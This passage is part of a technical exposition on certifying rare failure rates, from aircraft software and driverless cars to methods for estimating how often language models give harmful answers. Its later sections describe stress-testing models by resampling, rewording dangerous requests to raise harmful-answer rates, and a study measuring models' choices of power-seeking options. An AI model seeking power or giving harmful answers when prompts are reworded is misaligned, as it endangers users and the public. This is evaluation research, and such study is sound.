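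The correction can also go wrong when the population changes. Suppose that 40% of outputs fail in use, and the grader still flags 90% of failures and 2.5% of good outputs, as it did in the 500. It then flags 37.5% of all outputs. Subtracting the old two points gives 35.5%, which is too low. Solving Feng and colleagues' relation for the failure rate instead gives (0.375 − 0.025)/(0.9 − 0.025), or 40%, which is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also proposes an estimator that stays unbiased when the two samples come from different populations, as long as an assumption about the grader holds. Here, the assumption is that the grader's two error rates stay the same. If the new failures are harder to spot, the grader will miss more of them, and people will have to label a new sample to find out how many.

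## What a record without failures proves

The figure of 3,000 clean outputs needed to certify a failure rate of at most 0.1% comes from the exact binomial bound of Clopper and Pearson. This bound is simplest when the sample contains no failures.

### The rule of three

If a policy fails with probability q on each independent case, the chance that n cases all go well is (1 − q)ⁿ. After n cases without a failure, a verifier can reject every q for which this chance is below δ. The largest q she can't reject solves (1 − q)ⁿ = δ, so with confidence 1 − δ

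q ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

For small q, (1 − q)ⁿ is close to exp(−nq), so the bound is close to ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) = ln(20), which is almost exactly 3, so after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If the customs inspector opens 600 containers and finds that the adviser was right about every one, she can certify with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.5%. Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of 5%.

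When there are failures, the upper limit is the q at which that many failures or fewer would have probability δ. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, two to 6.3/n and three to 7.8/n. (In a two-sided interval, which Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use for harmful answers, each side gets half of δ, and the limit for zero failures is 3.7/n.)

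To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, a verifier therefore needs about three million clean trials, or 4.7 million if one trial fails. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 trillion because it does not account for how little the scores vary.

A good policy may still not pass. One that fails once in three million trials on average is three times better than required, but it has only a 37% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, a policy would have to fail no more than once in 58 million trials.

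A developer whose system fails during the test will want to repair it and start again. The repaired system is a new policy, so the earlier clean trials no longer count. Even if the count starts again from zero, the bound is valid only if the number of restarts is limited and the verifier accounts for that number. Suppose the repairs do nothing and the system still fails once in a million trials on average. Each new attempt has a 5% chance of reaching three million clean trials, so a developer who keeps restarting will eventually succeed, after about 19 million trials on average.

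### Losses too rare to appear in the sample

Suppose policy A loses 1.2 units in every case. Policy B loses 0.5 units in every case, and another million units in one case in a million. The rare loss adds one unit to B's expected loss, bringing it to 1.5, so B is worse on average.

About 90% of samples of 100,000 trials of B contain no large loss. In those samples the average loss is 0.5 and the sample variance is zero, so B's average loss appears to be less than half of A's. In the other 10%, a single large loss adds 10 units to the average, which makes B look many times worse than it is. No sample of this size gives an average near 1.5.

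The verifier can still compute a valid upper limit if she knows that no loss exceeds about a million units. By the rule of three, 100,000 trials without a large loss limit the rate of such losses to 3 in 100,000, so they add at most about 30 units to the expected loss. That limit is far too loose to show whether B is better than A.

If she can't name a largest possible loss, the trials give her no upper limit on the expected loss. Adding a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 10¹⁵ units to any policy raises its expected loss by a million units, but 100,000 trials will almost certainly not include that loss.

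Losses can also be spread over many sizes. Suppose each case loses at least one unit and the chance of losing more than x is 1/x, up to a maximum of a million. Half of all losses are then below 2 units, but the average is 14.8. Just over half of that average comes from losses above 1,000, which occur once in a thousand cases. A sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed.

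Capping large values, as the 2015 theorem of Thomas and colleagues does, is safe for a lower bound on rewards because it can only lower the average. It is unsafe for an upper limit on losses, because a limit calculated from capped losses can be well below the true expected loss. With a cap of 1,000, for example, B's large loss adds 0.001 to the expected loss instead of 1. A verifier who is worried about disasters should therefore certify their rate separately, and the rule of three gives the number of trials needed.

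### Why testing can't establish ultra-high reliability

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. A critical system in a civil airliner must usually have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is not absurd, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

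In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Certifying the rate at 95% confidence would require running the test three times as long with no failures.

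Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a Bayesian route. They assume that failures occur at a constant unknown rate and that the observer begins with a particular kind of complete ignorance about it. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and an observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to give it even odds of surviving a billion more.

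Developers hoped to shorten the test by extrapolating from the faults they had already removed. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. As the experimenters removed the first six bugs from one program, its chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard once 23 bugs were removed. But finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running the program at ten inputs a second. For the other programs, the corresponding figures ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

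The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so those that remain are increasingly hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini show this effect in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by 130 failures the ratio had risen to 70. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

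Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Each version would need only a few million test inputs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens partly because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so another team's version is more likely to fail on it too.

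Tests long enough to measure each version's failure rate may be much too short to reveal joint failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, over 300 times as often. A year of testing would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

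The limit these arguments set depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make this point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, where they deny that their earlier paper set one numerical limit for all systems. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something else goes wrong, so engineers can simulate far more emergencies than it will ever meet. The protection system for the British reactor Sizewell B had to fail on at most one demand in ten million. Showing this requires 30 million tests without a failure, which would take 35 days on one computer if each lasted a tenth of a second. A flight-control program gets new inputs ten or more times a second in ordinary use, so there is much less room to speed up its tests.

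### How far driverless cars have to drive

The best-known modern use of the rule of three concerns driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) compares them with the American road death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

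This demonstration requires the fewest miles. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that the cars were safer. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would take 161 million miles. At the time, Google's driverless cars had covered about 1.3 million miles.

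Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car through June 2026. It compares the crashes on these miles with the number average human drivers would have had in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published rates and differences.

| Outcome of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
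|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Waymo's mileage is now large enough to measure all three of these rates. For three crashes, the exact 95% upper limit on the expected number is about 7.8. If the human figure of 58 is right, Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death is at least 86% lower than the human rate, with 95% confidence.

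Deaths are still too rare to compare on their own. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison, and it doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category. Its 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only if nobody died. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

The wait may be much shorter than 500 years, because that estimate assumed a small fleet and a small improvement. If Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the 2013 national rate, 580 million miles would give it about an 87% chance of showing, by the exact binomial limits, that its rate is lower. Waymo (2026) reports that it now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it could reach that distance in about a year and a half. But the national rate includes motorways and motorcycles, so a fair benchmark for city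 streets could require more or fewer miles.

Waymo's record of no crashes with serious injury or death is much stronger evidence in Los Angeles than in Atlanta. Over Waymo's 67 million miles in Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes, and a driver no better than average would have had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of having none. Waymo's data also lists a 100% reduction in Atlanta, but Waymo has driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and an average driver would have avoided them all about 15% of the time. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate in Atlanta could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22.

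The comparison also relies on several judgements. Human crash counts come mainly from police reports, which miss many crashes, and Waymo corrects for this only in the figures for all injuries. The result also covers a limited range of driving, because the comparison leaves out motorways and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026).

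Another limit is that Waymo pools miles from all its software versions, so the result describes their average, weighted by the miles each version drove. If a new version has a fault that appears only in some unusual situation, every car running that version has the fault, and hundreds of millions of miles driven by earlier versions don't rule it out.

### Starting from a partial belief

A verifier may need fewer trials if she has some reason to trust the system before the test begins. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires her to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements she can defend, and uses the least favourable distribution consistent with them.

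Suppose the only thing she will say beforehand is that she is 90% sure the failure rate is at most one in ten million. She wants to be 95% sure that it is at most one in a million. The least favourable distribution places the 90% at exactly one in ten million, where a clean record is least likely for a system that good. It places the other 10% just above one in a million, where a bad system is most likely to survive the test. After n clean trials, the odds that the system is acceptable are at least

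(0.9 / 0.1) × exp( n × (10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷) ).

A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The odds start at 9 to 1 and reach 19 to 1 after about 830,000 trials without a failure, compared with three million under the rule of three. If she had begun only 50% sure, she would have needed about 3.3 million, so a weak belief does not reduce the number of trials needed.

As with any prior, she has to defend the initial 90%. Suppose that only 10% of the systems that reach her are really that good, and the rest fail twice in a million trials. Then only about 35% of those that complete 830,000 trials without a failure would be acceptable, although her calculation gives each at least a 95% chance. The method allows for anything she left unspecified about the failure rate, but it still depends on what she specified being correct.

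She might base the 90% on the developer's earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. If the observer begins with no opinion about the method, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes would give 90%. But a success means that the product really was ultra-reliable, and somebody would have to watch all eight earlier products for a very long time to know that. The new product must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

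Another possible starting point is the belief that a program has no faults. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice and proofs are evidence that a program is faultless, not evidence of any particular non-zero failure rate. Such evidence is especially valuable for systems with long lives, because a program with a 90% chance of being faultless has at least a 90% chance of never failing from a design fault, however long it runs, while one that fails once in a million hours will almost certainly fail within a billion hours. The belief is plausible for a short program that somebody can check line by line, but much less so for a system that nobody understands.

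### Making failures more common in a simulator

Most miles of driving test very little because nothing dangerous happens, so a simulator can skip them. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car on one trip in 100,000. An engineer simulates 600 such moments, and the car avoids a collision every time. By the rule of three, the car hits the pedestrian in at most 0.5% of these situations, so the rate of such collisions is at most one in 20 million trips. To show the same thing with ordinary trips, she would need about 60 million without such a collision.

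This is a simple case of importance sampling. The simulator produces dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality, and importance weights correct for the difference, as they do for records of someone else's decisions, but here the engineer can choose the sampling probabilities.

**Splitting** is useful when a failure develops in stages. Suppose one simulated trip in 100 brings the car dangerously close to a pedestrian, one in 100 of those brings it closer still, and one in 100 of those ends in a collision. The engineer saves the simulator's state each time a trip reaches a new stage and restarts many copies from there, with fresh random events. Multiplying the three proportions gives a collision rate of one in a million. With 10,000 runs per stage, about 100 would reach the next stage or, in the last stage, end in a collision. If the restarts behaved like independent draws,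 she could estimate the collision rate with a typical error of about 17%. That takes 30,000 runs, compared with about 33 million complete trips for the same precision.

Both methods assume that the simulator is right about how often dangers occur and how the car and other people respond. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as they do in the simulator, the true limit is ten times as high. The simulator must also include every important way to fail. Leaving one out makes the estimated failure rate too low, and running more simulations doesn't correct it.

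Waymo describes a study of this kind that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about situations that kill people now. But the set consists of crashes that human drivers had, so it can't include any that only an automated driver would cause.

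Splitting also requires a measurable sign that a failure is getting closer, such as distance for collisions. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually fails because of a specific and unobvious combination of events, without passing through recognisable levels of stress. A program may handle a million inputs correctly and fail on the next, with no earlier stage from which to restart.

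Faster tests also need an automatic judge. For the reactor shutdown system, another program would have to check whether each of the 30 million responses was right. If both programs contain the same mistake about when the reactor should shut down, the judge will accept the wrong response every time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) therefore warn that when computing makes extensive testing practical, the main limit on what one can claim is how trustworthy the test equipment and the judge are.

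### Adding evidence about the design

Engineers can also combine test results with what they know about how a system works. For example, they can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. The proof covers every possible input, including those too rare to appear in any test. But it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, so it is only as good as that description. The proof may also contain an error. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

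A second method uses the structure of the system. Suppose two separate channels can each shut down a reactor. Channel A is complex, and channel B is so simple that it may have no faults at all. The reactor is in danger only if both fail on the same demand, which can't happen if B is faultless. If one pessimistically assumes that a faulty B would fail whenever A does, then

chance of failure on a demand ≤ (chance that A fails) × (chance that B has a fault).

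A verifier can multiply A's failure rate by the probability that B has a fault without assuming that the two channels fail independently, an assumption that experiments had made very doubtful. This works because B either has a fault or doesn't, and this is the same for every demand. With 30,000 clean tests, she can limit A's failure rate to one in 10,000. If she also believes there is only a 1% chance that B has a fault, the product is one in a million. The rule of three would require three million tests to reach that figure, a hundred times as many. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes the calculation as pure arithmetic that any engineer can do.

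The 1% is the additional assumption, a judgement about B's design that no feasible test can confirm. Her doubts about the two channels must also be unrelated. Suppose the engineers who specified the system overlooked a situation that arises on one demand in 10,000, and both channels mishandle it. The system then fails 100 times as often as calculated. If the tests follow the same specification, they won't include that situation either.

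The customs inspector could use this structure with an adviser she doesn't understand. She could add a short rule that officers must open any container with a radiation reading above a certain level, whatever the adviser recommends. She can check this rule by reading it, and her protection against smuggled radioactive material then depends partly on the rule and the detector, and not only on the adviser's record. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend designing systems from the start so that their reliability can be analysed. For the inspector, this means choosing in advance which disasters her rules should cover. For any disaster she doesn't think of, she still has only the adviser's clean record and the rule of three.

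## Sampling language models for rare harmful outputs

A language model is easier to test than a car or a reactor because a verifier can give it the same prompt ten thousand times. If she also has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, she can compute the exact probability of any particular answer without sampling. But popular models answer billions of prompts a day, while safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands, so an answer too rare to appear in a test can occur daily in use. Several recent studies try to estimate or bound the rates of such answers with far fewer samples than the rule of three requires.

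### Which prompt arrives and which answer comes back

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and harmful instructions the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. If s(x) is the share of all prompts that are x, and e(x) is the elicitation probability of x, the model's overall failure rate is

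Σ s(x) e(x).

Models that behave very differently can have the same overall rate of harmful answers. Suppose model A always gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000 and never to any other, while model B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering any prompt harmfully. A verifier who takes one answer to each of a million random prompts will see about 100 failures from either model. If she instead takes 10,000 answers to each of 100 random prompts, she has a 99% chance of seeing no failures from A, but B will fail at least once on about 63 of the prompts. A malicious user has to find one of the rare prompts to get a harmful answer from A, but can get one from B by repeating any prompt enough times.

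To certify an upper limit on the overall rate, the verifier should take one answer to each of many fresh prompts. The prompt-answer pairs are then independent, so the rule of three accounts for chance in both the selection of prompts and the model's answers. She needs repeated answers to the same prompt only if she wants to know how risky that prompt is.

Three of the studies hold the prompt fixed, so chance affects only the answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a model answers a given prompt harmfully, and Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on the same quantity. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, study unusual texts that a small model writes from a fixed opening. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails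 in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompt, and in most of their tests the model always picks its most likely next token, which removes chance from the answer. Only Jones and colleagues set out to cover variation in both the prompt and the answer. They measure elicitation probabilities for a sample of prompts and forecast how high these will go in a larger sample.

### Asking the same question ten thousand times

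Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. None of the requests used a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's training. For each request, the researchers first took a single answer built from the most likely tokens, then sampled 10,000 random answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
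|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but it gave them to more requests after about 1,000 samples per request.

Another language model judged the answers, and at this scale even a tiny error rate matters. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even for a model that never gave a harmful one. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made false flags less often than this, at least on that model's answers. If false flags were equally likely on every request, a rate above about one in 50,000 answers would have produced a figure above 17.9%.

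Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues alter the internal activity of a copy of the model to make it refuse less often, and sample from the copy. Importance weights correct for the difference, as they do with a simulator that makes dangerous moments more common. Each harmful answer counts as its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy, and each harmless answer counts as zero. The estimate is the average over all answers from the copy.

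Suppose the original answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times and the copy does so half the time. In the best case, the copy gives every harmful answer exactly 5,000 times as often as the original, so each harmful answer has a weight of 1/5,000. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 250 are harmful. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of one in 10,000. The typical error is about 4.5% of the true rate. Sampling the original directly would take five million answers to be as precise.

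In the experiments, the saving was limited to a factor of 10 to 20 because real weights are far from equal. A stronger alteration makes harmful answers more common, but many of them are answers the original would hardly ever give. To keep the copy close to the original, Angell and colleagues mix some of the original's probabilities into the copy's at each token. They can also let the original take over after the first few tokens, so that later tokens don't affect the weight. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

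On most requests, estimates from 1,000 answers by the copy agreed with estimates from 10,000 answers by the original. But the comparison left out requests for which none of the original's 10,000 answers were harmful, and it is imprecise for those with the fewest harmful answers. With one harmful answer in 10,000, the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.00025% to 0.056%. Some of the published estimates are far too small to check this way. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate is 5 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, the original would produce one harmful answer in about 200 billion, on average.

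The estimate is unbiased, but it can easily be too low if the copy rarely gives one kind of harmful answer. Suppose half of the original's harmful answers are in a style that the copy uses only once in 100,000 answers. A sample of 1,000 answers from the copy will almost certainly contain none in that style, so the estimate will be about half the true value, and nothing in the sample will show that it is too low.

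Even an accurate estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk from another prompt with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each. The most dangerous rewording of the Phi-4 request had an estimated 0.15% probability of producing a harmful answer, 300 million times that of the original wording. For another request, rewording raised the estimated probability from less than one in a million to 19%. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, but direct sampling of the highest-rated rewordings produced harmful answers at rates in line with the estimates.

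### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

If wording matters this much, a verifier wants to know how bad the worst of the many prompts users send will be. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The highest elicitation probability in a set of n prompts will usually be near Q(n). Jones and colleagues find that −log Q(n) approximately follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in n divides −log Q(n) by about the same factor.

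Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts shows that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each further factor of ten, one prompt in 10,000 will reach 10⁻² and one in 100,000 will reach 10⁻¹. We would then expect a set of 100,000 prompts to contain one that elicits the harmful output about once in ten tries, even though the worst prompt in the test does so only once in 10,000.

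To make such forecasts, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability e into a score,

ψ = −log(−log e),

and plot it against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The double logarithm ensures that the forecast probability always stays between 0 and 1. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions, the highest values of a random quantity follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which the share of prompts above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises.

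A line through ten points depends heavily on which prompts happened to be in the test. If the worst prompt in the example had an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the same two-point calculation would give a forecast of about 1% instead of 10% for the worst of 100,000 prompts.

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to make forecasts, then checked the forecasts against larger sets. In another experiment, they used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and measured how often the model chose power-seeking or similar options in multiple-choice questions. They compared their method with fitting a normal distribution to all the scores. The table shows the factor by which each method was typically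 wrong, converted from its average error on a logarithmic scale.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal distribution of all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, dangerous substances | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, dangerous substances | 20 | 320 |
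| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

The normal distribution underestimated the highest elicitation probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. This is because it mostly reflects ordinary prompts, while the risk comes from unusual ones.

The line's errors are very uneven. Its forecasts came within a factor of ten of the highest elicitation probability 72% of the time (86% when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000). But the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude implies that the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Jones and colleagues give no interval that a verifier could use to judge whether her forecast is among that 28%, and they list uncertainty estimates as future work.

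In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues also measured only the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which they could read directly from the model's token probabilities, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they took 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and used a keyword to check whether each answer contained useful instructions. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

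The third quantity in the table, the chance of at least one harmful answer, can be high even if no prompt is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, sampling one answer per prompt gives a 63% chance that at least one is harmful.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking longer ones would take millions or billions of prompts. They expect the method to extend to such numbers, since a billion prompts is only a little further along a logarithmic axis. This is optimistic, because a test can miss a rare type of prompt entirely. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 is in a rare language and always gets a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing none of these, in which case the line fitted to the ten highest scores would carry no information about them. The forecasts also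 tended to be too high in an experiment on choosing between two models to write test prompts, and the error grew over longer ranges. A verifier may prefer forecasts that are too high to ones that are too low, but the growing error is a reason to distrust much longer forecasts.

The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the distribution changes, and they point out that real attackers adapt to the model.

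Angell and colleagues supply the part that Jones and colleagues found expensive, an efficient estimate of the probability of any harmful answer. They also predicted the worst case on unseen prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the other 70% well. But the second set was only about 2.3 times as large as the first, and because they split the rewordings at random, it contained mostly new wordings of requests that were also in the first set. The result therefore provides little evidence about new kinds of request.

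### Small steps towards rare outputs

The methods of Dorman and colleagues and of Eshra and colleagues reach rare outputs gradually, as splitting does for simulated car crashes. They therefore also need a score that measures how close an output is to the event of interest.

Dorman and colleagues use TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained to write children's stories, and ask how often it writes something hard to read. They score each text with a standard readability formula based on letters per word and words per sentence. Their method starts from a finished text, cuts it at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. The new version replaces the old one if it scores higher, and otherwise replaces it with a probability that falls as the drop in score grows. After many such steps, a text with score φ appears in proportion to its ordinary probability times exp(βφ), where β sets how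 strongly the method favours high scores.

Dividing by exp(βφ) therefore recovers the ordinary probability, apart from a constant. Dorman and colleagues find the constants by running the method at several strengths, close enough that neighbouring runs produce some of the same scores.

They compared this with 4.2 million ordinary texts, which took about the same amount of computation. The gradual method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than they could estimate from the ordinary texts. However, doubling the number of steps changed some of the estimates for the rarest outputs by nearly 100%, so those are probably reliable only to the nearest order of magnitude. The runs that most strongly favoured hard texts often got stuck on one text that repeated a syllable dozens of times. The 96% intervals come from resampling the runs, so they are approximate and may be misleading if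 all the runs get stuck in similar places.

The method doesn't work directly with a yes-or-no label for harm, because an answer that is halfway to harmful gets the same score as a plain refusal. Dorman and colleagues suggest guiding it with a graded score instead, such as a count of suspicious words. The method needs only the model's texts, not its weights, although a company's service would have to let the verifier restart the model partway through an answer.

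Eshra and colleagues apply splitting to prompts. They mainly study answers of at least 20,000 tokens, which waste computation but aren't harmful in themselves. To make a prompt, they draw 200 random numbers and convert them into 40 tokens using the geometry of another model's vocabulary. Small changes in the numbers produce similar prompts, so they can keep the prompts with the longest answers and explore nearby ones.

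With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, a tenth of the first 1,000 prompts produced answers longer than 878 tokens. Eshra and colleagues varied those prompts to get a new set in which every answer was longer than that, and a tenth of these exceeded 1,719 tokens. In the next set, a tenth exceeded 8,118, and in the last, about a third reached 20,000. Multiplying the proportions gives

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%.

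This took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling would have found about one such answer in the same number of prompts. The estimate for GPT-5.4 at its highest effort was 1.3%. Nearly all of its longest answers contained no visible text, because hidden reasoning had used up the allowance.

In four settings where Eshra and colleagues also sampled directly, the average of five runs fell within the exact binomial interval each time. They claim accuracy only within the range these checks cover.

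The probabilities refer only to the artificial prompts, which few users would type. When Eshra and colleagues built the prompts from a different model's vocabulary, one model's rate of overlong answers fell from 55% to 0.9%. They therefore warn against reading their results as rates in ordinary use. The results can still help compare models if all of them get the same artificial prompts. With one common set, the estimated rate of overlong answers among ten openly available models ranged from 0.13% to 100%. The model with the highest rate exceeded the limit on all 200 prompts tried.

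### A lower bound that needs no confidence level

All the results so far are estimates. Nazeri and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on how often a model answers a given prompt harmfully.

Plain sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero for the rate of a rare event. If none of the sampled answers is harmful, the data are compatible with a model that never gives a harmful answer, however many answers the verifier sampled. If the true rate is four in ten million, the verifier must sample 2.5 million answers on average before the lower bound can rise above zero.

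But if she has the model's weights, she can add up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers she finds. Suppose she finds three different ones, with probabilities of 4, 2 and 1 in ten million. The model can give only one answer at a time, so it gives one of these three seven times in ten million. Its total rate of harmful answers can't be lower than that. In general,

rate of harmful answers ≥ Σ P(y),

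where the sum runs over all the different harmful answers y that she has found. There is no δ in this bound because it doesn't depend on a random sample. It doesn't matter how she found the answers, either. A poor search finds fewer of them and gives a lower bound that is still true.

Nazeri and colleagues search through possible beginnings of an answer, prioritizing those that are fairly probable and that produce activity inside the model similar to that of harmful answers. Once a beginning is harmful, they count every continuation as harmful, so they can add the probability of all its continuations at once. The total is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, and it can only rise as the search continues.

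Each experiment was limited to 1,000 generated tokens, enough for about 70 ordinary answers from Llama 3.2 3B. On one dangerous request, the highest lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer was about 6 × 10⁻⁷, while ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens gave a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of 4.9% at 95% confidence. When the model was set to choose tokens less randomly, the lower bound was only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. A bound this small shows that a harmful answer is possible, but by itself it gives no reason to expect one even in a trillion attempts.

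However, a tiny lower bound doesn't show that harmful answers are rare. In another experiment, 10% of the ordinary samples from Llama 3.1 8B counted as harmful, which gave an exact binomial lower bound of 2.7%. For the same prompt and settings, the guided search gave a lower bound of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, because it found only a minute share of the harmful answers. The search is most useful where ordinary sampling finds no harmful answers.

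In most of these experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a list, so strictly speaking, the proofs are only about those words. This is less of a problem than errors in judging answers usually are, because the verifier can read the few answers that contribute most to the bound and remove any that are harmless.

Estimates like those of Angell and colleagues also give a lower bound on the true rate, if the verifier accepts a confidence level. Each estimate is a weighted average that is never negative and equals the true rate on average, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true rate. With 95% confidence, the true rate is therefore at least a twentieth of the estimate, so an estimate of one in 10,000 from fresh samples would imply a rate of at least one in 200,000.

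### Why an upper limit still takes many samples

A lower bound on harm can show that a model is dangerous, but a verifier needs an upper bound to certify that a model is safe. None of the five methods provides a useful upper bound for rare failures.

| Study | Source of chance | Main assumption | Access needed | Result | Rarest probability reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Prompt and answer | The highest scores continue along a line, and future prompts resemble tested ones | Token probabilities or many repeated answers | Forecast | Worst of 90,000 prompts |
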